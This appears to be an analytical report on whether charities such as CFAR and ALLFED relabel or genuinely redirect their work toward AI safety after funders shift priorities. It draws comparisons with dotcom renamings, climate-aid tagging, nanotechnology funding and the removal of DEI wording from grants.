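By then, CFAR was also making a bolder claim in the report's appeal for donations: that it was one of the best available bets for using money to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), especially for donors who wanted MIRI's research to grow. Whether CFAR deserved that priority depends heavily on how good MIRI's research was. The report itself said that donors who thought little of that research should lower their estimate of CFAR.

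### Would the aim bend the methods?

The most careful objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness, had attended one of the first workshops and was a modest donor. He agreed that AI risk was very important and was happy for CFAR to run seminars on it, but he thought neutrality protected methods that were still new. If the staff believed AI was the most important cause and spent their days and evenings with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only ways of thinking that led to that belief. Even if they were perfectly honest, they would learn only from people who thought like them.

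He also worried that nobody could tell whether the teaching worked. Anyone can check the temperature to see whether a group fighting global warming is making progress. In AI safety, only technical experts could judge progress, and CFAR proposed to train the best of them. He asked how many of those experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failing.

A supporter of the change answered that people plan better together when each knows the others are committed to the same goal, and that an officially neutral group cannot offer that assurance. The lawyer was not convinced that this justified going from half of CFAR's work to all of it. He said he would probably stop donating, and another small donor did stop.

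CFAR promised some safeguards. Its teachers would give students all the information they would want, even if it might lead them to a conclusion the staff thought wrong. They would also introduce students to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and avoid methods that worked only if students did not know about them. But CFAR would not spread its effort evenly over every use of reasoning, because it was too small.

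Later accounts suggest that the lawyer was right about the danger but wrong about when it began. Salamon has since said that in the early years she wanted the workshops to teach Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on evidence, because she thought it helped people follow the argument about AI risk. The aim was therefore already shaping the lessons while CFAR was officially neutral. (One reader doubted that the argument needed any such preparation, having been convinced years earlier by a short story about postage stamps.)

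In a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon also wrote that she used to be most interested in participants who might do good work on AI safety, give money or help build the community. She had been too tired to take much interest in people whose unfamiliar skills might have broadened CFAR's own thinking. This is very close to the narrowing that the lawyer predicted, but she was describing the whole period from 2012 to 2020.

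Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR curriculum director, made a harsher criticism in the comments on CFAR's 2025 announcement of new workshops. He said some staff had agendas for participants, often unstated and not all about AI, that could take priority over the participants' own interests. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants, and he gave no details that outsiders could check.

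There is also evidence that the AI goal had little effect on most of the teaching. The new workshops no longer have that goal, but about two thirds of their material comes from the old ones. Keeping that material would have been odd if it had been designed mainly to lead people towards AI.

### Money or an old motive

CFAR's finances in 2016 fit the suspicion that it was following its funders. A poor fundraiser the previous winter had left it with very small reserves. In July, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted it $1,035,000 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016). Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* that it considered CFAR's management and operations below its usual standard, but it made the grant largely because the workshops had drawn talented people to causes it favoured, particularly AI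 risk.

A smaller grant was tied even more closely to AI. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, awarded CFAR $111,757 to train 45 promising AI students in the thinking skills most relevant to alignment. Kumar (2016) published the details in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* in September, more than two months before the announcement.

But Salamon had long been interested in AI. She joined the field in 2008, when she estimated that about twenty people were doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs. She wrote in 2025 that, starting in 2012, she had worked on CFAR to help people concerned about AI risk feel less isolated by giving them a community. The first camps included a class or two on AI safety. She also wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave mostly because CFAR recruited for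 MIRI. If so, the 2016 grants added to a kind of funding CFAR had always relied on, and CFAR was not responding to a sudden shift in funding.

CFAR and its funders also influenced each other. Open Philanthropy believed that CFAR's workshops had played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which later paid CFAR to work on AI.

Salamon's account comes years after the events, and people tend to remember their motives as more consistent than they were. But the account is unflattering, since it shows that an officially neutral school had a purpose many participants did not know about. The early classes and the donors also support the account. So the 2016 announcement was partly a disclosure of an old motive, although the grants may have made it easier to disclose.

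Two of CFAR's early leaders, Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith, did not share that motive. They had joined in 2012 to build a neutral organisation, and Salamon admitted that she had handled this badly. The argument resembled Lewis's examples more closely for staff like them, who came to teach reasoning and later heard that it was crucial for AI.

Salamon's case differs from Oliver's because she already cared about AI when she chose to teach reasoning. Her choice of method still deserves some suspicion, because she had run a school of reasoning for four years when she concluded that good reasoning was what AI safety lacked most. She might have concluded otherwise if she had compared keeping the school open with closing it and funding research directly, but the announcement did not include that comparison.

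After about five quiet years, CFAR began running workshops again in 2025, without the claim about AI. Salamon now thinks it is unhealthy to ask people to make sacrifices because "this'll help with AI risk somehow". She worries that participants who get used to deferring to such promises will be easier for cult leaders to exploit. She wants staff and participants to judge the workshops by benefits they can see for themselves, and says she would rather close CFAR than return to the old approach.

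CFAR probably raised less money because it dropped its AI argument. Manifund's *CFAR 2025/6 Fundraiser* records that the appeal fell short of its goal, though CFAR had received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor earlier in 2025. Donors were becoming more interested in AI when CFAR made the change, so an organisation that cared only about income would probably have kept the argument.

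### AI tools for reasoning

The main attraction of building AI tools that help people think is that software can reach millions of people, while a CFAR workshop has about 25 guests. Forethought discussed such tools in April 2026. They might check a politician's claim against the evidence, find the assumption a plan depends on, or estimate how likely the plan is to work.

Most of this work is new. It needs engineers and capable language models, so nobody could have done it well in 2016. An organisation that moves staff from workshops to these tools is therefore redirecting its work, not just relabelling it, as it would be if it called an old debating course preparation for AI.

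Funding new activity can still be a poor use of money. AI companies already have good commercial reasons to make their systems reason well, so a donor may only make a tool available sooner. Suppose a fact-checking tool would improve public decisions by 100 units a year, and a company would release an equally good one in two years anyway. A donor who pays for the tool now adds 200 units, however long people use it. That head start could be extremely valuable if the most important decisions about AI fall within those two years, but it will hardly affect the transition if they come later.

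The best opportunities are therefore tools that companies have little reason to build, perhaps because the users cannot pay or because honest answers would annoy customers. Even these tools help only if people use them. An official who wants to justify a decision already made can ask an AI system for one-sided arguments, and a propagandist can use the same ability to find persuasive evidence. A builder who claims to help the AI transition should be able to name who will use the tool and which decisions it will change.

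### Forecasting

Forecasting platforms ask people, and increasingly AI systems, to put probabilities on future events, and score the forecasts when the results are known. Advocates argue that this would help the AI transition because many choices depend on when a capability will arrive or how likely an accident is. Sceptics answer that a better forecast is useless if nobody acts differently because of it.

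An invented example shows how both can be right. A regulator is deciding whether to require a safety test that costs 100 units and would prevent an accident costing 1,000. If the chance of an accident is 5%, the expected loss is 50, so the regulator does not require the test. The test is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%.

Suppose a forecasting team can investigate further, with an 80% chance of revising the risk to 1% and a 20% chance of revising it to 21%. At 21%, the regulator requires the test and saves 210 units at a cost of 100, a gain of 110. Because this happens one time in five, the forecast has an expected value of 22 units. If the team could only revise the risk to 3% or 7%, the regulator would not require the test in either case, and the forecast would be worth nothing however accurate it was.

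Suppose engineers could use the same money to cut the test's cost from 100 units to 40. The regulator would then require it even at a risk of 5%, for a gain of 10. The forecast is better than this direct technical work if the regulator always listens to it, and about equally good if the regulator listens half the time. So forecasting can compete with direct work on AI, but its advocates need to identify a decision close enough for a forecast to change and a decision-maker who will pay attention.

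The questions that matter most for AI are also hard to score. Salamon called CFAR's approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A reader of Salamon's announcement pointed out a weakness in the Brier score. The table illustrates it for an event that does happen, and the last column gives the penalty under the logarithmic score, which the reader preferred.

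| Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 13.8 |

The Brier score gives more weight to the difference between 50% and 40% than to the difference between 1% and one in a million. For an AI catastrophe, the second difference matters far more, since a 1% risk would justify huge precautions and a one-in-a-million risk might justify hardly any. The logarithmic score clearly separates a forecaster who says 1% from one who says one in a million, but only if the event happens. If it doesn't, both get almost perfect scores, and it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell which of them was right. There aren't hundreds of similar questions about AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to establish their skill on more ordinary events and hope that it carries over.

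A forecasting group has redirected its work if it replaces its election questions with questions about AI capabilities, chosen with the officials who will use the answers. If it keeps its old tournaments and says they train society for the AI transition, it is making the same argument CFAR made in 2016. Both arguments need evidence that the skill spreads to the people making the decisions, and that evidence is missing.

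### From legal priorities to AI law

The Legal Priorities Project made an unusually clear shift to AI among groups concerned with law and government. It began as a group of legal researchers asking which problems their profession should work on to benefit the long-term future. Its 2021 research agenda covered AI, synthetic biology and the design of institutions, with space governance and animal law as further possibilities. It is now called the Institute for Law and AI and describes itself as a think tank on the legal challenges that AI poses.

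This is redirection, because the organisation dropped subjects as well as changing its name. Like CFAR, it narrowed its work to something it already cared about, since AI was on its old agenda. Donors also have to believe less to support the new focus than to support a general claim about law. They can look at a proposed rule on who pays when an AI system causes harm, and judge whether it is sound and whether legislators might adopt it. A claim that legal research in general makes societies wiser, and therefore better at handling AI, would be much harder to check.

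The institute still works through law, though, and lawyers are likely to overrate what law can do.

### Does better government help with everything?

Advocates of general reform, such as hiring better civil servants or making agencies test their policies, argue more broadly that AI will reach governments through tax, policing, defence, energy and much else, so a government that works better should handle AI better too. This is a reason to think general reform would help with AI. It is harder to show that such reform should be a priority for people who want AI to go well, because most of the effort in improving government as a whole goes to things other than AI.

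Suppose a government will make 1,000 equally important decisions over the next few years, ten of them about AI. A general reform would improve each decision by 1%. For the same cost, a team of AI policy specialists could improve two of the AI decisions by 20% each. A donor who cares about all the decisions gets 1,000 percentage points of improvement from the reform and 40 from the specialists. A donor who cares only about AI still gets 40 from the specialists but only 10 from the reform, because the improvements to the other 990 decisions don't matter to them.

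The reformers' best reply is that nobody knows which decisions will matter for AI. A choice about electricity grids or immigration might affect it more than any AI law. Suppose one decision will prove decisive, and specialists have to pick two to work on in advance. If they can narrow the field to ten equally likely candidates, they have a 20% chance of picking the right one. If they would improve that decision by 20%, their average improvement is 4%, counting the times they pick wrongly. The general reform improves the decision by 1% whichever it is. The two approaches are level with 40 candidates, and the reform is better with more than 40.

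General government reform can be the better choice even for a donor interested only in AI, if AI policy is hard enough to foresee. But if specialists can already tell which few agencies will regulate AI companies or buy AI systems for the army, the uncertainty is too small to favour reforming the whole government. The reform may also come too late, since changing how a civil service hires and promotes people can easily take a decade.

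A more capable government could inspect AI companies more thoroughly, but it could also use AI to watch its citizens or to race a rival country towards more powerful systems. How much a reform helps therefore depends on what the government wants, who can stop it, and how well it works.

A reformer who took all this into account would probably change plans and start with the agencies most likely to deal with AI, by helping them hire technical staff or by strengthening the courts and auditors that oversee them.

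## How often do these claims follow a change in funding?

Nobody seems to have counted how often charities start saying that their work helps AI go well after their funding changes. Researchers have studied relabelling more closely in science and foreign aid. There are fairly good records of where some donors' money went, but much thinner records of what charities said before and after. CFAR's history could be used to argue either that its claims followed funding or that they didn't. It announced its focus on AI a few months after two AI-related grants, but stopped arguing that its work helps AI go well while donors were becoming more interested in AI.

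### Where the money went

The most precise figures are for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that AI received $29.4 million of the $34.2 million SFF allocated that year, or 86%. Biosecurity received about 7.5%, and all other global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, received about 0.5%.

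The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms the total of $34.33 million but does not sort the grants by cause. The analyst sorted them using the websites of 89 organisations. The AI share would be 82% if it included only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and 89% if it included every organisation that does some AI work. As a partial check, the grants to SecureBio and SecureDNA in the official list add up to $2,254,000, exactly the analyst's lowest figure for biosecurity. More than a quarter of the total is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

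The 86% does not show how much the fund changed, because the analyst had no equally careful figures for earlier rounds, only an impression that they were more varied. The analyst also classified organisations by their work over the last two years, because many past grantees had moved into AI. If the fund supported a group's nuclear risk work in 2022 and its AI work in 2025, the AI share would rise even though the money went to the same group. Part of the shift in funding may therefore come from charities changing their work.

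The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to widen its causes again in 2026, with separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Each round would get $2–4 million, out of an expected total of $20–40 million. When it announced the animal round, the fund used the animal advocates' argument that the treatment of animals today may shape the values of AI systems. It said it would consider any work for animals but was "particularly interested" in work that combines AI and animals, so an animal charity that applies has an obvious reason to mention AI.

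The changes at Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, are harder to interpret. Its main donor, the foundation Good Ventures, stopped funding several kinds of work. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours listed some of them, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can be sentient, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI. Several of these work on AI, so Good Ventures was not simply moving money from older causes to AI. One critic argued that the funder was avoiding certain groups and associations, and that describing this as a withdrawal from "cause areas" was misleading. Both accounts come from outside the organisation.

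Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, according to Julian Hazell, who works there.

The largest sums have not yet reached charities. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company has promised 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund will not pay for political work and that the company named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use.

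Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at about $37.8 billion, using Forbes's estimate that each founder held 1.8% of the company. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. If the founders still hold the same shares, the pledges are now worth about $150 billion. They are not legally binding, and the share price could fall.

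Money made from AI also doesn't have to go to AI causes. As Transformer pointed out, employees who give through GiveWell would mostly pay for bed nets, medicines and vaccines.

### Groups that shrank and groups that moved

The closest thing to a list of affected organisations is a December 2025 comment by David Denkenberger under Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025). Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works out how to feed people after a nuclear war or a collapse of industry. He wrote that ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) had been forced to shrink, and that five other groups had been forced to move almost entirely to AI. He was unsure how much funding had been lost, and acknowledged that his position might bias him.

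The table compares his list with what is known about each group from other statements.

| Group | Denkenberger's account | Other evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLFED | Shrank | Halved its team in 2025, kept similar projects and added an argument about AI | Mostly relabelling |
| GCRI | Shrank | Still worked on catastrophic risks in general in 2024 | Neither, as of 2024 |
| ORCG | Moved to AI | Worked on pandemics and general risk management in 2024 | Unclear |
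| Global Shield | Moved to AI | Began as an advocacy group for all catastrophic risks | Unclear |
| Good Ancestors | Moved to AI | None from the group itself | Unclear |
| EA Hotel | Moved to AI | None from the group itself | Unclear |
| Institute for Law and AI | Moved to AI | Changed its name and dropped other subjects | Redirection |

ALLFED is the only group on the list with a detailed sequence of dated statements. SFF had supplied most of its money for years, but in a November 2024 appeal, ALLFED (2024) reported that SFF's grant that year was about an eighth of the average for the previous three years. The appeal barely mentioned AI beyond naming an "AI-enabled cyberattack" as one possible disaster. In a review of its year published the same month, ALLFED (2024) said it had sharpened its mission around failures of the global food system.

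The argument about AI became prominent the following spring, in Denkenberger's *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025). The appeal asked for $800,000 and said that SFF had cut its support because its priorities had shifted toward AI safety. A new section explained that AI could raise nuclear tensions, make it easier to engineer a pandemic and enable cyberattacks that stop food production. Denkenberger argued that extra money for resilience was competitive with extra money for AI safety, even if advanced AI arrived soon, because AI might cause the disasters ALLFED was preparing for.

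By November 2025, ALLFED had halved its programmes and its team. It described its field as part of a "multilayered defense against AI risk", but was still seeking money for some of the same projects as a year earlier. One would keep essential workers safe in an extreme pandemic, and another would study how to survive a nuclear war that also destroyed industry.

ALLFED made the new argument after the cut, and its projects changed much less than its description of them, so this is mostly relabelling. But the sequence fits the fundraising explanation less well than it first seems to. The November 2024 appeal also came after the cut, yet it put almost no emphasis on AI. And ALLFED was already comparing its work with AI safety before the emergency appeal. A comment under the 2024 appeal said that published analyses had found ALLFED's work "likely more cost-effective" than AI safety for improving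 the long-run future. A year later, while it was losing money, ALLFED had weakened this claim, its boldest, by changing "likely" to "potentially".

ALLFED's Denkenberger also disclosed the lost grant and said that AI safety should get more money in total than resilience. His argument may be right, but it did not win back the old funder. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, less than the $40,000 it had already advanced.

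GCRI is harder to connect with the shift. It had received nearly $450,000 from SFF by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* page, and it is not on SFF's published list for 2025. But it lost two team members in 2023, according to a summary by the Live Forever Club, a year before SFF cut its grant to ALLFED. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (Baum, 2024) describes fellows working on peace in East Asia, links with the insurance industry and catastrophic risk in Africa, so GCRI had not become an AI organisation by then.

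The earlier work of two groups that reportedly moved to AI is documented. ORCG (2024) described work on pandemic management in Latin America and a handbook on emerging risks. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, which held a summit on catastrophic risk in September 2024. If both groups had moved almost entirely to AI by December 2025, they did so in little more than a year. Denkenberger's comment does not show whether they started new projects or described their old ones differently.

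### Rebranding as AI safety

Relabelling can also make a description more accurate. In 2025, an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people who once called themselves effective altruists now said only that they worked on AI safety. Local and university groups were changing their names in the same way. The essay opens with a retreat where only three or four of about 25 guests were vegetarian, far fewer than the essayist would once have expected. The scene illustrates the complaint, but it is fictionalised and so isn't evidence for it.

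A defender could say that the new names describe the groups' work more honestly. By the essayist's account, the movement's groups had long judged their success mainly by how many people they moved into AI careers. The essayist worried that people who drop the broader name also stop asking whether AI work is the best way to do good, and which kinds of AI work are worth doing.

Some readers blamed the funders. One argued that a few donors supply almost all the money and care more about specific AI projects than about ethics or good reasoning, and that 80,000 Hours gets much of its budget from Open Philanthropy. The reader thought leaders weren't simply chasing grants, because people also come to believe what suits their funding, organisations choose leaders who fit it, and those with other goals get frustrated and leave. An organisation could change completely this way without anyone saying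 something they didn't believe.

The essayist thought leaders had more freedom than this suggests, because perhaps 200 people in the world are qualified to lead such work, and a funder would hardly drop one of them for speaking a little more openly about their values. When pressed, the essayist conceded that such a leader would be on "a shorter leash". The same reader also noted that funding can have the opposite effect. A group that does not trust its AI funders to keep paying may broaden its message to attract donors who care little about existential risk.

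A similar debate in 2026 showed that people can misjudge the funding itself. A participant who works outside AI wrote that money for non-AI projects had dried up. Another replied that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it had planned to give GiveWell for 2026. Founders Pledge had also moved $140 million to its causes in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. The first participant admitted overstating the point, but said there were far fewer fellowships and small grants for individuals than five years earlier.

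Both could be right, because a large health charity may be growing while a young philosopher who studies how to compare causes can no longer find a grant. Finding out whether a claim followed a loss of money therefore requires looking at the finances of the group that made it, which could be losing money even as the movement's total spending rises.

### Charities that kept their old case

Many charities hope for money from AI companies without claiming to help with AI. Before the Anthropic listing, The Information, a technology news site, reported that philanthropies were already talking to potential donors at AI companies, and that the beneficiaries might include shrimp and wild animals. A shrimp charity doesn't need to argue that its work affects the AI transition if the donor already cares about shrimp. The temptation to relabel depends on what donors want to achieve, and a donor who became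 rich through AI may have goals unrelated to AI.

Coefficient Giving's extra money for GiveWell is a much larger counterexample. The funder was rapidly increasing its AI grants, yet GiveWell's recommended charities did not have to present malaria prevention as AI safety. Smaller funders have also continued to support older causes. In 2025, Founders Pledge paid for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started.

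Some people also accept that AI is the most important problem but carry on with other work, without claiming that this work is the best way to help with AI. In the 2026 debate, the participant who works outside AI said this was true of many colleagues. They had spent years acquiring degrees and contacts in their fields, often on the movement's advice, and did not plan to start again.

### Why timing proves little

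A claim can follow a change in funding without being caused by it, because AI progress can change the minds of donors and advocates at the same time. Suppose that after seeing an impressive new model, a donor decides to fund AI safety and the director of a health charity concludes that AI will affect her work. The donor can redirect the next grant within weeks, but the director needs a year to rethink her strategy and publish it, so her claim appears after the funding has changed.

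A reader of Bouchard's essay made a similar point about the whole movement. The reader argued that AI was growing so fast that, by 2025, people looking for large ways to do good would have noticed it even without the few early thinkers and institutions to which critics often trace the movement's interest.

A claim made before the money arrives can still be a response to it. Some members of the movement were publicly discussing large expected donations from Anthropic staff in December 2025, almost a year before the listing, so a charity that began to talk about AI then may have had those donations in mind.

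Groups that refuse to change are also easy to miss. Some close. Others take less part in the movement, as the same participant in the 2026 debate described. A global health specialist with time for two conferences a year may learn more at a global health conference than at one where most people discuss AI. Observers in the movement then hear fewer people defend health work for its own sake, even if nobody has changed their mind.

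An invented example shows how much these problems can matter. A researcher compares 100 charities that lost a major funder with 100 similar ones that did not. At first, 10% of each group say their work helps AI go well. Two years later, 40% of the surviving charities in the first group say so, compared with 30% in the second.

The share of charities that mentioned AI rose by 30 percentage points in the first group, whose funding was cut, and by 20 points in the second, whose funding was not, so the cut explains at most about 10 points of the rise. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 charities in the first group closed, and none of them had mentioned AI. The 40% is then 32 of the 80 survivors. As a share of the original 100, it is 32%, only two points more than in the second group. The true effect could be anywhere between 2 and 10 points, because some of the closed charities might have started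 to talk about AI had they survived.

### A count that could separate the explanations

A useful count would start with a sample of organisations drawn from before the funding changed. SFF publishes its grants, so a researcher could include every group it funded from 2021 to 2023, even those that later closed. The comparison group would be organisations of similar size and field whose main funders kept their priorities. For each organisation and year, the researcher would collect the main funding appeal and a list of projects with their costs, using web archives where the originals are no longer online.

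Two people who do not know the funding history would then read each appeal and record whether it makes no claim about AI, a claim of benefit or a claim of priority. Separately, they would compare the group's projects with those of the year before. A group has relabelled if it adds a claim about AI while at least three quarters of its spending stays on the same projects. It has redirected if at least half of its spending has moved to new projects aimed at AI. Cases in between need a separate category. The researcher should also ask when each group learned that its funding would change, since groups often find out months before the public does.

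The four explanations from the start of this report predict different results:

| Explanation | Where claims about AI should rise | What else the count should find |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates notice real connections | In both groups, after advances in AI | More claims in fields that AI clearly affects, and some new projects |
| Advocates rationalise | In both groups, especially where staff have long careers in the cause | The same claims in private, with the old projects still ranked first |
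| Fundraisers say what donors want to hear | Mainly where the funder changed its priorities | Claims in appeals to AI donors but not in other publications |
| Selection decides who gets heard | Hardly at all among organisations followed from the start | Silent groups closing or leaving, and new groups that begin with a claim about AI |

Fundraising and rationalisation would be the hardest explanations to tell apart, because losing a grant also gives staff a reason to convince themselves that their cause helps AI go well. Anonymous surveys could help, because a fundraiser who mentions AI only to appeal to donors might admit it there.

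The count would also have to be fairly large. With 90 organisations in each group, about as many as SFF funded in 2025, a researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of telling a rate of 30% from one of 50%. Telling 30% from 40% with the same reliability would take about 350 organisations in each group, which probably means including several funders.

Most of the Anthropic money has yet to arrive, which gives a rare chance to record what charities say beforehand. Later changes in Anthropic's share price could then help to separate the effect of money on what they say from the effect of AI progress. Another reader of Bouchard's essay pointed out that the internet kept growing after many of its early companies failed. Similarly, if Anthropic's shares lost half their value while AI systems kept improving, donors would have less to give but AI would matter just as much. If charities courting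 those donors then made fewer claims about AI, that would be good evidence that the claims had followed the funding.

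## What happened in other fields when funding moved?

Nobody has made this count for charities and AI, but there are rough equivalents in other fields. The clearest example of a reward for a change in wording alone comes from the stock market during the internet boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) looked at companies that announced a change to an internet-related "dotcom" name. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than normal market movements would explain. Companies that did hardly any internet business gained about as much as those that did a lot, and the shares showed no sign of falling back afterwards.

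A company can change its name with some paperwork and new stationery, so investors were offering a great deal of money for very little work. The 74% measures the size of that incentive, but it doesn't show how many companies changed their names because of it or what they did next.

### Climate aid with no climate in it

Researchers have also measured the response in foreign aid. Since 1998, donor governments have had a standard tag, the Rio marker, for aid projects that help limit climate change. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2010; later journal version 2011), Michaelowa and Michaelowa compared the tag with the descriptions of all 636,962 projects that 21 donor countries reported from 1995 to 2008. They searched the descriptions for keywords, judged the results by hand and rechecked nearly 9,000 marked projects that the search had missed.

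| What the description shows | Marked as climate-related | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to climate change | 4,321 | 12,238 |
| Too little detail to tell | 2,867 | – |
| Not relevant | 3,226 | 614,310 |

About 41% of the marked projects were clearly related to climate change, and 31% clearly were not. This test was generous because it counted projects that help people adapt to a warmer climate, which the official definition did not include. Only 27% of the marked projects clearly helped to cut or absorb emissions, as the definition required.

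Some of the errors look like carelessness. Belgium marked a festival of love films and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Nobody trying to fool voters would choose those projects. Donors also failed to mark 3,254 projects that did limit emissions, more than the 2,798 they marked. An agency trying to exaggerate its record would surely have marked the missed projects first.

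But the marking also varied with politics, which we would not expect from carelessness alone. The share of projects with the marker rose by about 0.1 percentage points for each extra percentage point of parliamentary seats held by green parties, regardless of what the projects contained. Michaelowa and Michaelowa call such effects relatively small, but 0.1 points is not trivial when only 1.6% of all projects had the marker. Donors with more effective civil services over-marked less, which suggests that carelessness mattered too.

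They add in a footnote that the same political factors seemed to have little effect on how much real climate aid governments gave, so green voters apparently got more projects labeled as climate aid without many more real ones. A government with a fixed aid budget has to cut something to pay for a new climate project, whereas labeling an old project as climate aid costs nothing and few voters will check.

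### From chemistry to nanotechnology

The White House announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. By 2003, Congress had set aside $2.4 billion for it, and Eric Drexler was complaining that researchers were relabelling work they had done for decades. Drexler was not neutral, because he had popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, and little of the money went to those. But Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to the subject, made much the same charge in *"Nano" A Gigantic Label*, describing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science that had been given a new name.

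How scientists presented their ideas affected their funding. *Selling science* (Lo, 2015) analysed nanotechnology-related grants that the US National Science Foundation awarded from 1976 to 2005. Early entrants could gain by working in the field's most fashionable area and by linking their ideas to several established fields, though both strategies had drawbacks. The benefits shrank as the field became accepted, and both the benefits and the drawbacks were greater for less experienced scientists. If charities are similar, a well-chosen description will help most in new areas and for groups without a track record.

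Scientists were adapting their language for the NSF, which was in turn adapting its own for Congress. Gallo (2009), in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, traces how the agency justified basic research to Congress by its benefits to the nation, shifting the emphasis from the Cold War to economic competition as politics changed.

The best evidence on what happened inside laboratories comes from Ireland, which began funding nanotechnology in 2001. Battard (2014), in *Policy Makers' Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline*, compared the physical surroundings, professional identity and ways of thinking of six research teams. Policy had partly reorganised the laboratories and equipment to suit nanotechnology, but the teams' identity and thinking still mostly followed the older disciplines. Six teams are too few to show how common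 this is, but they show that an organisation can go beyond relabelling its work without fully redirecting it, by moving into a new building and carrying on with much the same science.

The nanotechnology label may have had a larger effect over a longer period. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones recalls being asked whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if the funding ended. He first thought they would relabel their work again and carry on, but then decided that two changes would last. Scientists had got used to working across disciplines, and they had come to value making devices that do something over testing theories and characterising materials. This is one insider's impression, and Battard found that scientists from different backgrounds still faced barriers in a shared laboratory.

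*Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) suggests how research can gradually come to match a label that was first used to attract funding. A broad term first brings money to a loose collection of projects. Funders then build programmes and research centres around the term, and researchers come under pressure to show that their work is relevant to it. In membrane science, dedicated research later fulfilled some of the promises made in the 1970s. Someone who checked two years after a funding shift might therefore see only relabelling when the work had just begun to change. A charity with a new mission statement and old projects may likewise change its work later, but that might be too late for a donor who expects the AI transition within a decade.

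### Words that researchers had to remove

In 2025, American researchers faced pressure in the opposite direction. Executive orders of 20 and 21 January targeted programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and what the orders called "gender ideology". In March, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told its staff to sort awards by the role DEI played in them. Any "DEI language" had to be removed from awards that did not support DEI activities.

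This is relabelling ordered by the funder, since the research could continue once the words were removed. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes how the reviews also changed what the government counts as minority health research. A researcher who searched for keywords could easily conclude that the work had stopped. Anyone who measured charities' interest in AI by counting how often they mention it would have the same problem.

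*Science under Threat?* (2026), which examines the effect on economics, uses a list of 197 suspect terms. Of these, 130 appear in an appendix published by the minority on a Senate committee, and news reports found that the NSF's own screening list closely matched it. NIH added an automated screen in December 2025, after the courts had thrown out its earlier directives, and it reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms. According to a class action filed in September 2026, the tool's makers took the words from grants the government had terminated. These figures are counts of suspect words, not of deletions, and the NIH screen came too late to explain edits made that spring.

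*Science under Threat?* also found an effect on research that does not acknowledge any federal funding. The estimates hardly changed after accounting for universities that had closed or renamed their DEI offices or were short of money, so the most likely explanation is self-censorship. People who don't depend on a funder today may still be careful about what they say, perhaps because they hope to apply later. Charities that began to talk about AI before the Anthropic listing may have had the same hope.

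### The price of a new topic

Persuading people to change the work itself is much more expensive. NIH sometimes invites applications on topics it has chosen, and the economist Kyle Myers studied which scientists respond. In a 2018 version of his paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018), he estimated that shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), also concludes that the costs of switching are large.

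Scientists applied more often when more money was available, but the topic's similarity to their earlier work mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder who announces a new topic will therefore get applications mainly from people already working on something very similar.

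Researchers who do move far may also produce worse work. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further it is from the researcher's previous work, a pattern they call the "pivot penalty". Part of the penalty may arise because people whose research is failing have more reason to move. Still, the penalty appeared almost everywhere in science.

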